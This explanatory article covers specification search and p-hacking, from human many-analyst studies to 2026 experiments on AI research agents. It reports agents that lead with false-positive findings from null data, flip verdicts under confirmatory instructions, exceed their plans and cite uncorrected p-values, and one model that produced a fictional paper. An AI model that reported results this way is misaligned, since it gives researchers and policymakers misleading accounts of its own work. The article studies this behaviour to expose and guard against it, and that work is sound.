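# Selective analysis and specification search by AI research agents, and safeguards against it

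## How can a correctly computed result still mislead?

An AI research agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes and runs analysis code, reads the output and decides what to do next, with little or no human input. Some researchers now give such an agent a dataset and a question and get back a finding. The agent may try many defensible analyses and let the results influence which one it reports, which is called specification search. Every number in the report can then be correct while the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reader sees only one analysis and doesn't know about the others.

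The problem is much older than AI, and the statistics behind it are the same whether a person or a program does the searching.

### One trial, many analyses

Suppose a city offers a job-training course with 500 places, gets 1,000 applicants, and draws lots to decide who gets in. A year later, an analyst compares the two groups. The *estimand* is the quantity the study sets out to estimate, stated independently of the method. Here it might be the average effect of a training place on monthly earnings twelve months later, among people who applied. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that this effect is zero.

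Even if the course does nothing, the two groups will not earn exactly the same, since the lottery put different people in each. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data, assuming the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A single valid test of a true null hypothesis therefore gives a significant result one time in twenty. The threshold is meant to keep this share, called the false-positive rate, at 5%.

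To compute a p-value, the analyst has to make many choices besides the estimand. Earnings can come from tax records or from a questionnaire. People who left the city can be kept in the sample or dropped. The comparison can adjust for age and previous earnings, or for neither, and the calculation of uncertainty can treat applicants as independent or as grouped by training centre. A *specification* is one complete set of such choices, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method of computing uncertainty. Some of these choices leave the estimand unchanged. In a randomised trial, for example, adjusting for age aims to estimate the same effect more precisely. Other choices change the estimand without making the change obvious, as when restricting the sample to women means the analysis estimates the effect for women only.

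Now suppose the course has no effect on anything, and the analyst tests six outcomes: earnings, employment, hours worked, benefit claims, debt and self-rated health. Each test has a 95% chance of being non-significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all six are non-significant is 0.95^6, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one false positive. For *k* independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*. This chance passes 50% at 14 tests, reaches 64% at 20 and exceeds 99% at 100.

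Those six p-values are all computed correctly. If the analyst reports all of them, a reader can hold the smallest to a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by six (the Bonferroni correction, the simplest of several adjustments for multiple tests). A reader who sees only the smallest has no reason to apply a stricter threshold.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but specifications run on one dataset rarely are. People who work more hours tend to earn more, and two regressions that differ only in whether they adjust for age use the same people and nearly the same numbers. This overlap lowers the chance of at least one false positive below the formula's value. In the extreme case, six copies of one test have the same 5% false-positive rate as a single test. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who measures two outcomes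 with a correlation of 0.5 and tests the first, the second and their average. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of simulated samples, compared with the 14.3% expected from three independent tests.

Twenty tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level yield one false positive on average, whether or not the tests are correlated. Correlation makes the false positives cluster, so if an analyst finds eight of twenty closely related specifications significant, all eight may reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

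Testing several outcomes is only one of the freedoms a researcher has. Simmons and colleagues simulated four common ones in experiments with no true effect, starting with 20 observations per group. They measured the share of 15,000 samples in which at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher is free to do | Samples with a false positive |
|---|---|
| A. Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
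| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

Each freedom looks minor alone, but together they make a false positive more likely than a correct null result. Even with a stricter threshold of 1%, the false positive rate is still 21.5%. The small samples do not cause most of this. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test is as likely to give a p-value below 0.05 with 20,000 people as with 20, although a false positive in the larger sample appears to show a smaller effect.

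These rates assume a researcher who uses every available freedom, so they reflect what is possible more than what researchers usually do. Simmons and colleagues still thought the rates were conservative, because real researchers have more than four freedoms. They also cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results to decide when to stop collecting data.

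They also demonstrated this with real participants. In one experiment, undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The statistical method was legitimate, but listening to a song cannot change a person's age.

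### Forking paths

The crudest form of this problem is p-hacking, a specification search that pushes a result's p-value below the significance threshold. Some people deliberately run regression after regression until one is significant, but a p-value can also lose its meaning without such effort, even when the analyst runs only one test.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described four ways an analyst can arrive at a test. The analyst can have only one test in mind from the start, choose one of many possible tests before seeing the data, or choose a sensible test after looking at the data and run only that one. The analyst can also fish, which means running many tests and reporting the best. Researchers who know they did not fish tend to conclude that they chose their test in advance. Gelman and Loken argued that most of them instead ran a single test but would have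 run a different one if the data had come out differently.

One example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. The theory predicts that context matters. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. Researchers must also choose where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification and whether to include independents. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and a reasonable person looking at the data will find the version that suits them without realizing they have searched for it.

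The job-training trial shows why a single test of this kind is no safer than fishing. The analyst plots earnings for men and women separately, notices that the gap between trained and untrained applicants is wider among women, and tests only the women. If chance had made the gap wider among men, the analyst would have tested the men instead. With two groups of equal size and equally variable earnings, and no true effect, this habit yields a false positive 9.75% of the time. Testing both groups and reporting the better result gives exactly the same rate, because the analyst who runs one test has already used the plot to pick the group with the better result.

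*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between two probabilities. For an analysis fixed in advance, a valid test guarantees that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below 0.05 is at most 0.05. The reader of a chosen analysis needs that probability to stay at or below 0.05 *given that the analyst chose this analysis*, which the ordinary calculation does not guarantee. It can exceed 0.05 if the choice depended on the same data that produced the p-value, even if the analyst did not intend to find a favourable result.

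Gelman and Loken conceded that this argument is odd because it faults a published study for what the researchers would have done with data they never saw. They replied that a p-value is already a statement about hypothetical data, so anyone who uses one has to accept questions about how they would have analysed other samples. For human researchers, the answers to those questions can't be checked. Gelman and Loken could point to decisions that seemed to depend on the data, and could note that the researchers they criticised never claimed to have fixed every detail beforehand, but they could not rerun the same researchers on different data.

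They also said the problem is mild when real effects and samples are large and measurement is precise, because most sensible specifications then agree and the analyst's choice among them matters little. The problem is worse when effects are small and data are noisy, as they are in much of social science.

### What happens when many people analyse one dataset

Analysts have more room to select a result when defensible analyses of the same data diverge widely. Since 2018 several projects have measured this divergence by giving one dataset to many analysts. The first, by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), tested whether football referees are harder on players with darker skin. Its 29 teams used 29 different specifications, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive.

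Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, and their dataset has since become a standard test for AI agents. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the well-known hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Every team received the same immigration figures and international survey data, with the surveys covering 31 countries in up to five waves. To remove the usual reasons for selective analysis, the organisers made every team that finished a co-author whatever it found, and had each team submit its analysis plan before running its models.

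The 71 teams still got widely varying results. They produced 1,253 estimates, between 1 and 124 per team. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The hypothesis was rejected in 54, supported in 23 and judged untestable with the data in 12. Breznau and colleagues coded 107 recurring design decisions and researcher characteristics, which together explained under 5% of the variation in the estimates.

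The teams' results show how many reasonable models an analyst could choose from. An analyst who preferred either conclusion could have found a respectable model that supported it. The results don't measure p-hacking, because the teams had so little to gain from any particular answer.

Part of the scatter in results comes from teams answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the referee data and found that once the research question and the estimand were precise, results varied only within a narrow range. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argued that teams in the immigration project were likewise testing several hypotheses as if they were one, because the data held at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. Breznau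 and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that sharper hypotheses are valuable but replied that they had meant to reproduce a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis in words and some data that seem to suit it.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement matters less for selective reporting than for the reputation of social science. Leaving the estimand vague is one of the easiest ways to hide an analytic choice. An analyst who tests all six policy questions, finds an effect only for housing, and writes that immigration erodes support for the welfare state has switched estimands after seeing the results. The criticism suggests specifying the estimand before the analysis begins, which leaves fewer analyses to choose from.

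The teams' results clearly varied, but it is less clear whether their own opinions steered their choices. Breznau and colleagues found no association between researchers' characteristics and their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same estimates and found an association with the teams' views on immigration. Before the analysis, the organisers had asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In the raw data, the average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 on a standardised scale, but 11.9% of the estimates from anti-immigration teams were negative and significant, against 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjustment, mainly for academic discipline, the average gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Five design decisions accounted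 for about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups.

Borjas and Breznau attribute the earlier null result to its control variables. The first analysis held the specification constant while testing for an effect of opinion. If opinion works by changing the specification, holding it constant removes the effect being tested. That reasoning is sound, but the estimate is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers and then traced the association to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams whose results went against it. They report that the effect is no longer significant with those points restored, and that it also disappears under the outcome definition and weights of the 2022 paper. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness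 Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism and noted that their article had acknowledged its small sample and secondary data.

Several projects have found that competent people with the same data and little incentive to cheat reach opposite conclusions. It is plausible that their prior views push them in a predictable direction, but in this dataset that finding depends on a handful of modelling decisions about which the experts disagree. The ideology result is therefore not a settled human benchmark for judging AI agents.

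### What a research agent changes

In a typical session, as Gunsilius and colleagues describe it, a researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent and types a question. The instructions may specify a research design in detail or be as open as "find me something interesting". The agent opens the files, writes code, runs some preliminary analyses, revises them based on the output, then settles on an estimate and reports it with the code that produced it. This is the third or fourth procedure in Gelman and Loken's scheme, depending on how many results the agent looks at before it settles on one. Unless the instructions fix the hypothesis and the test completely, the agent has usually learned a good deal about the data before it decides what to test.

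Some social scientists now use agents of this kind, but most had not taken them up by early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March 2026. Four in five had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Doctoral students and postdocs used agents more than twice as often as tenured professors.

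These survey figures may be biased in either direction. Anthropic makes Claude Code, the tool that 86% of the agent users named. It recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. But the question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used one through a desktop application. The survey also measured how much respondents produced, not how sound their work was. Agent users had posted about half a working paper more over six months than comparable colleagues, but that gap may simply reflect who adopts new tools early.

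Searching across specifications can mislead in the same way whether a person or an agent does it, but agents change the conditions of the search, starting with the effort each additional specification takes. For a human analyst, each additional regression takes time and attention, which puts a rough limit on the search. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task to two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for twenty independent runs each, from research design to written conclusion with no human intervention. Claude Code submitted an average of 53 estimates per run, with 107 in one case, and Codex submitted an average of 18. Twenty of the original human teams, drawn at random, had averaged 16. The counts cover only submitted estimates, so they aren't evidence of selective reporting, but they do show how easily agents can produce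 many estimates.

Researchers can also select among whole runs, which take little effort to repeat. Breznau and colleagues needed 73 teams to see how far analyses of one dataset can diverge, but a single researcher can now run the same agent twenty times on one question, read all twenty conclusions and keep one. Even if each run contains one planned test and no search, the researcher has still selected the result. The formula from the job-training trial applies with runs in place of outcomes, although the effect is smaller because runs on the same data tend to resemble one another.

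Some differences between agents and human analysts help the reader of a result. Human analysts rarely keep a record of the regressions they abandoned, and may not remember them. The software around an agent can keep a run log, a complete record of the code the agent executed and the results it saw. A reader can use this log to count the tests behind a p-value instead of guessing. However, the count is complete only if the reader has the logs from every run. If a researcher discards nineteen runs and publishes only the log of the twentieth, that log will be accurate, but it will not show the reader that the other runs took place.

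With an agent, a researcher can also observe the counterfactual in the forking-paths argument. The researcher can reset the agent, give it the same prompt with a different sample of the data, and see whether it picks the same analysis when the results are less favorable. Gunsilius and colleagues build a statistical correction on such replays. Their method assumes that the prompt is fixed and was chosen without regard to the data, which restricts how people can work. If a researcher rewords the question because the first result was dull, replaying the agent will not reproduce that choice.

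## Do agents select favourable results without being told to?

Researchers can measure how strongly an agent favours significant results by giving it null data, which are simulated or shuffled so that the true effect is zero. Any significant result is then a false positive, and an agent that chose one valid test beforehand would report a false positive in about 5% of datasets. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave null data to four current agents and asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported significant results in 54% to 98% of datasets.

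### A simulated trial with no effects

The data came from a simulated randomised trial of an employment-support scheme. Each dataset has 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the people at each site enter the scheme. The data record nine outcomes six and twelve months later: employment, weekly hours, monthly earnings, financial security, food insecurity, debt in collections, psychological distress, self-rated health and enrolment in training. They also include pre-trial characteristics such as age, sex, parenthood and education. The equations that generate the outcomes leave out the scheme, so it has no effect on anyone.

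A codebook fixed the estimation method as a linear regression of an outcome on assignment to the scheme and on site, with optional controls and a standard formula for the uncertainty. The agent could still choose the outcome, follow-up, participants and controls. According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and the agent should explore the data as it saw fit, comparing outcomes, follow-ups and groups of participants. The agent was also asked to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, but it was not asked for a significant result.

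Each agent analysed 100 datasets, and the researchers dropped the few runs that ended in an error or a refusal.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it had run (median, significant reports only) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 |

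Within each company's pair, the stronger model had fewer false positives. But with about 100 datasets per agent, some of these rates are uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way, and four agents are too few to show that more capable models select less.

A rate of 98% could also mean that the agent's code was wrong, for example by understating the uncertainty. Gunsilius and colleagues could check this because they had each agent save a script that reran only its chosen analysis. In a companion experiment, they kept the prompt and codebook the same but made the scheme truly raise employment. They then ran Luna's scripts from that experiment on fresh data in which the scheme had no effect. The scripts gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about as often as a valid test should. Luna's code was therefore sound, and its false positives came from using the same data both to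 choose an analysis and to test for an effect.

The companion experiment also shows that a significant result from Luna is little evidence that the scheme works. Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable datasets when the scheme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, and in 98% of datasets when it did nothing. A single test of employment at twelve months, fixed in advance, was significant in 79% of the datasets with the effect and would be significant in about 5% without it, so a significant result from that test is about sixteen times as likely when the scheme works. In 12 of the 99 datasets, Luna led with an outcome that the scheme did not affect, even though the scheme did affect other outcomes.

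Luna, Sol and Sonnet must have searched over groups of participants or sets of controls, as well as outcomes and follow-ups, because their false-positive rates all exceeded 60%. Nine outcomes at two follow-ups allow 18 tests on the full sample. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%, of datasets. They are not independent, because the simulation builds the outcomes from two shared underlying traits, and anyone without a job has zero hours and zero earnings. An agent that ran only these 18 tests and always reported the best one would therefore have a false-positive rate below 60%.

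Analysing subgroups quickly adds tests. The full sample, men, women, parents, non-parents, people with and without a job at the start, and the four sites make 11 groups. Testing 18 outcomes in each gives 198 tests before the agent varies any control variables. Many of these tests overlap, but about 76 independent tests would be enough to reach Luna's rate.

The 54% for Opus is below the 60% ceiling, so it could have come from the 18 main tests alone, but Opus's own counts show that it looked beyond them. In the reports where it led with a significant finding, Opus typically counted 378 tests, about four times as many as Luna. With that many tests, at least one will almost always be significant, yet in 45 of 97 datasets Opus led with a result that was not. If it searched as widely in those runs, it passed over significant results. The number of tests an agent runs is therefore a poor guide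 to its false-positive rate, which also depends on how the agent chooses among the results.

### The same experiment on real data

Simulated data may be tidier than real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Luna on three published economics studies. The first evaluated a workplace wellness scheme, the second showed working mothers a video about the long-run financial effects of employment choices, and the third surveyed consumers about ethical purchases. For the wellness and video studies, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which keeps the real outcomes, missing answers and correlations between variables but breaks any link between treatment and outcome. For the consumer survey, they added a column for an invented information module that no respondent had seen. They made 34 datasets from each study.

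Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of the 102 datasets (97.1%) before the replay-based correction. The rate was 100% for the wellness study, 97.1% for the video study and 94.1% for the consumer survey. Luna probably did not recognise the studies, because the researchers had renamed the variables and changed the dates, and they found no mention of the original authors or titles in the session logs. All three studies had preregistered analysis plans, but the researchers withheld these to avoid restricting the choices they wanted to observe, so the 97.1% applies to an agent working without a plan.

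### Did the prompt cause it?

The prompt arguably called for this behaviour, because it invited the agent to explore and return one compelling finding, and few people find a null result compelling. It also required a discussion of the finding's exploratory nature, which gives the reader some warning. On this view, the agents did exploratory research as instructed, and it would be a mistake to read their p-values as results of confirmatory tests.

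This objection is partly right, because choosing a finding to lead with is a different task from judging whether the scheme worked. But the prompt also asked for a *defensible* finding, and it is defensible to report that a trial of 2,000 people detected no effect on any of nine outcomes. That result is also useful to a team planning its next study. Opus led with a non-significant result almost half the time under the same prompt, so the wording did not force the agents to pick a significant one.

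Agents also produce too many false positives under more neutral instructions. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents tried out models for forecasting financial returns and judged whether any could beat the historical average. In samples with nothing to predict, they claimed success 16% to 44% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 8% for a conventional regression test adjusted for the number of tests. The agents produced fewer false positives but missed more of the real predictors when the instructions named a significance level and left them to decide how to carry out the test.

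These rates are lower than the 54% to 98% in the employment trial, which fits the idea that asking for a compelling finding makes selection worse. But the comparison is loose because the experiments also differ in task and scoring. The forecasting data also contained at most one real linear predictor, and the paper cautions against applying its error rates to other research problems.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined why agents find effects in null data when they have a specific question to answer. It used datasets from BLADE, a benchmark for agents that analyse data, whose questions include whether having children makes people less likely to have extramarital affairs. The vast majority of "yes" answers on null data involved at least one of two errors: the agent misunderstood statistical significance, or it tried several models and trusted the most significant one.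 The second error is specification search, and agents made it here when simply asked a question. Misunderstanding significance cannot explain the rates in the employment trial, because Gunsilius and colleagues counted p-values rather than relying on the agents' interpretation of them.

### What the word "exploratory" can repair

An honest label does help, because readers then know that the agent chose the analysis after seeing the data and that someone should test the finding again on new data. This retest protects a team well, since Luna's chosen analyses gave false positives only about 5% of the time on fresh datasets. A team with a false lead then wastes a study, which is better than adopting a mistaken policy.

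However, readers cannot tell from the label "exploratory" how far to discount the p-value, because an agent can use it whether it chose the result from three tests or from 378. If the tests are independent and all the null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or less is about 3% with three tests and about 98% with 378.

The label also leaves the estimate too large. If about half of the 2,000 participants have jobs, a difference in employment must be at least about 4.4 percentage points to be significant. In a subgroup of 500, it must be at least about 8.8 points. The true effect is zero, so a false positive overstates it by at least that much, and the overestimates are largest in the smallest subgroups. A team that used such an estimate to plan its next study would recruit too few people to detect any smaller effect that might exist.

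A warning works only if people read it. With the statistics hidden, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol judge whether the first 800 characters of each report of a significant finding gave a concrete reason to doubt it. Calling the finding exploratory did not count. The last column below shows each agent's share of openings without such a reason, multiplied by its overall rate of significant findings.

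| Agent | Significant reports with no reason for doubt in the opening | Such reports as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 85% | about 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 70% | about 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | about 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | about 19% |

More than half of the significant reports from each Claude model opened with a statement that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive a correction for multiple tests, so the headline rates of 74% and 54% overstate how often Sonnet and Opus would mislead someone who reads the opening. Even so, 19% is nearly four times the rate for a single planned test. These figures also depend on the judgement of one model, which was among the agents tested.

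A person or program that collects only the p-values does not get this protection, because the agents always returned the uncorrected p-value for their chosen finding, even when they had calculated a correction elsewhere in the report.

### Papers written by agents

These experiments measure agents on tasks that researchers designed to reveal selection. Papers that agents write about real policies could show whether agents also select results in ordinary use. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab produces such papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares them with articles in leading economics journals, counted 912, all written entirely by language models. In a tournament that ranks the papers, one of Google's Gemini models judges them in pairs on identification strategy (how a study separates cause from correlation), novelty,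 policy relevance, execution and scope. Statistical significance is not a criterion, although the judge might still prefer a paper with a clear effect.

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an earlier project that extracted 651 APE papers. Its title is a question about p-hacking, but the project's main goal was to study the rhetoric agents use when presenting policy evaluations to human readers. A newsletter essay on the site Personal Learnings describes the agents' writing as cautious and notes that they often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between places that adopted a policy and places that did not. Neither the size of the collection nor its cautious tone shows whether the agents selected their results, because an agent can hedge every sentence and still present the most favourable of 300 tests.

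The distribution of test statistics would be more informative. If authors search until they reach p = 0.05, their p-values may bunch just below it. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues) found bunching in papers that economists had just submitted to a journal, so peer review cannot be the only cause. Peer review could not cause any bunching in agent-written papers that have never been through a journal. But the true effects of real policies are unknown, so a significant result in any one paper may be correct.

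Bunching is also a poor measure of how much searching took place. The research methods blog Data Colada made this point in response to a claim that p-hacking or selective publication is more common with some economic methods, including difference-in-differences, than with randomised trials. Bunching appears when the search is slow, meaning that each attempt changes the p-value only a little, as adding one control variable often does. A researcher who stops at the first significant result then tends to land just below 0.05. In a fast search, such as switching between pairs of experimental conditions, each attempt gives a nearly unrelated p-value, so the first significant one can fall anywhere below the threshold. In Data Colada's simulations, both kinds of search raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow search caused bunching.

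An agent that jumps between outcomes and subgroups, as in the employment trial, searches quickly, and if it also reports the smallest p-value it finds, that value will usually be far below 0.05. When every null hypothesis is true, the smallest of 90 independent p-values averages about 0.011. A chart of such results would show many p-values near zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence of strong effects.

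Luna's p-values did clearly bunch below 0.05 on a narrower task. Gunsilius and colleagues asked it how New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise affected fast-food employment, and told it to lead with the most statistically compelling result. They ran it nearly 3,000 times on different subsamples of the restaurants. The data and the basic design were fixed, so Luna mostly varied how it measured employment and which controls it used, and these changes probably move the p-value in smaller steps.

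A smooth distribution in the APE papers would therefore not rule out selection. Bunching would suggest some searching, but it would not show which findings are false, or how many. The agents' frequent use of difference-in-differences also complicates comparison with human-written papers on experiments, because that method gives an analyst many small adjustments to try. A more direct test would give the same agents placebo policies with randomly drawn adoption dates and count how many of the resulting papers report an effect.

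## What happens when the user wants a particular answer?

Nobody told the agents in the employment trial which effect to find, but users often want a particular answer. A city that paid for a training course hopes that it works, and a doctoral student hopes to confirm a hypothesis. Several experiments from 2026 add such a preference to the prompt, leave the data unchanged and compare the reports.

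The user's wish for a particular answer can influence an analysis in three places. In the job-training trial, an agent under pressure to report a benefit could change the specification until the estimate rises, for instance by dropping people who left the city. It could also keep the estimates but change the *decision rule*, which turns estimates into a verdict on the hypothesis. "The course works if earnings rise significantly" might become "the course works if most outcomes improve". Or it could change only the wording, calling a small, non-significant rise in earnings "a promising sign".

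Changing the specification biases the estimates. If the decision rule changes instead, every number in the results table stays correct but the verdict is biased, so a reader who checks only the numbers will miss the bias.

### Open requests and refusals

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on data from four published political science papers covering four research designs. All four papers had found no effect or almost none, so an agent that reported a clear effect had probably searched for it. Across 640 runs, the experiment combined two framings of the research with four kinds of instruction that put increasing pressure on the agent to find a significant result.

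According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions. When openly asked for significant results, both agents refused on the grounds that this was scientific misconduct. But they complied when the request was presented as legitimate, and searched systematically across specifications. The estimates grew more in research designs that left more room for choice.

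Other evidence suggests that refusals depend on the model and the request. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude for the most statistically compelling result in the New Jersey minimum-wage data, it explicitly refused to pick one. The study behind those data is famous, so they reran the test with the names, scales and years disguised to check whether Claude had avoided selection only because it recognised the source. They caution that this behaviour does not establish that Claude models resist selection. Both Claude models in the employment trial often led with false positives.

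Requests for outright fraud also get mixed responses. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* describes a test of 13 language models with requests that ranged from honest curiosity to blatant academic fraud. Claude usually pushed back, while xAI's Grok offered a completely fictional paper. Refusals therefore provide some protection against users who openly ask for misconduct, but much less against users who sincerely believe that running one more specification is good practice.

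The papers used in the experiment by Asher and colleagues were already public, so the agents may have known the original null results, which could partly explain why their estimates were stable under ordinary instructions. The experiment also used only four papers for four designs, so differences between designs could be due to differences between datasets. Still, there is a good statistical reason to expect the design to matter.

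### Why a randomised trial leaves less room

Suppose the training course has no effect, a quarter of applicants have a degree, and a degree adds 1,000 euros to monthly earnings. If a lottery assigns the places, the share of graduates in two groups of 500 will typically differ by about 2.7 percentage points by chance, so adjusting for education typically moves the estimated effect by about 27 euros. With 50,000 people per group, it typically moves the estimate by less than 3 euros.

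Now suppose people sign up by choice instead of by lottery. If 30% of those who join have a degree, compared with 20% of those who don't, an analysis that ignores education will attribute a gain of 100 euros a month to the useless course. A larger sample does not shrink this error. The usual measure of uncertainty does not include it either, because it covers only chance differences between the groups, and this difference is systematic.

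An analyst of such an observational study must decide whether to adjust for education, age, previous earnings, health and neighbourhood. Each combination of adjustments removes a different part of the gap between the groups, so defensible specifications can give very different estimates. In the randomised trial, all these specifications estimate the same effect and mostly give similar results, so an agent under pressure has less to gain from switching between them.

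This protection applies only if the question is fixed. The employment trial was randomised too, but its agents could still choose the outcome and the group of participants.

### When the verdict moves and the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues measured estimates and verdicts separately. Their agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, both older than the models in the employment trial. The agents tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the data that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. In each run, the agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, carry out the plan, submit a table of estimates and choose one verdict: support, lack of support or not testable.

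Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three instructions. The first was neutral. The second gave the agent a persona (a role or prior belief assigned in the prompt), that of a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who therefore favours tougher immigration laws. The third, confirmatory instruction told the agent to select, from defensible analyses, the results that best fit the hypothesis.

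The persona had little visible effect. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 on a standardised scale for both agents. The number of runs with a verdict of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which is well within chance. But 20 runs cannot rule out a moderate effect. An experiment would need about 100 runs per condition to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 25%.

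The persona may have changed how the agents worked, though not in a consistent direction. Claude Code tended to include more countries, while Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and between years. No single change was statistically detectable. Neither agent clearly followed the eight design decisions that Borjas and Breznau linked to ideology among the human teams, although that link is disputed.

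The confirmatory instruction had a much larger effect, but only on one agent's verdicts.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a run's estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

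Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% to 90% support under the confirmatory instruction, even though about three quarters of its estimates still gave the hypothesis no significant support. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in these data, so a verdict of support is not necessarily wrong. But the same agent drew opposite conclusions from the same data when the instruction changed, which is evidence of bias.

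Claude Code's estimates may have shifted slightly, but with 20 runs per condition, the rise from 18.7% to 26.0% is too small to distinguish from chance. Even under the neutral instruction, an average run produced 53 estimates, about ten of which significantly favoured the hypothesis. An agent told to look for support could cite those without running anything new.

Claude Code also produced many more estimates than it seemed to have planned. Alizadeh and colleagues counted the combinations of policy outcome and immigration measure in each plan and compared that count with the number of estimates delivered under the neutral instruction. Claude Code planned about 20 per run and delivered 2.6 times as many. Human teams planned about 10 and delivered 1.8 times as many. Codex matched its plans on average, although individual runs delivered from 2 to 58 estimates.

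The figure of 2.6 does not measure how far agents broke from their plans, because the count of planned analyses leaves out robustness checks. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans included a check that drops one country at a time and re-estimates the model. With 13 countries, this check adds 13 estimates for each model it covers, all of which would count as exceeding the plan. Still, the comparison shows that an agent with a plan can end up with far more results than the plan's main list of tests suggests.

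### How the decision rule lost its hold

Suppose an agent estimates the effect of immigration on six policy outcomes. Two estimates are significantly negative, three are negative but not significant, and one is positive. A typical rule in Claude Code's neutral plans was to declare support for the hypothesis if at least four of the six estimates were significantly negative, so here the hypothesis would fail. It would pass under a rule that only required most estimates to be negative, since five of the six are. An agent that wrote down no rule in advance can choose either one after seeing the results.

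Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to plans that lacked an explicit decision rule. Under the confirmatory instruction, 12 of 20 plans had no such rule, compared with 9 of 20 under the neutral one (8 elsewhere in the paper). At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral ones.

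However, missing rules cannot account for most of the change. If the confirmatory instruction had only raised the number of plans without a rule from 9 to 12, the rates of support under the neutral instruction would predict about 3 verdicts of support, but there were 18. Support also rose among runs that stated a rule, from none of 11 under the neutral instruction to at least 6 of 8 under the confirmatory one.

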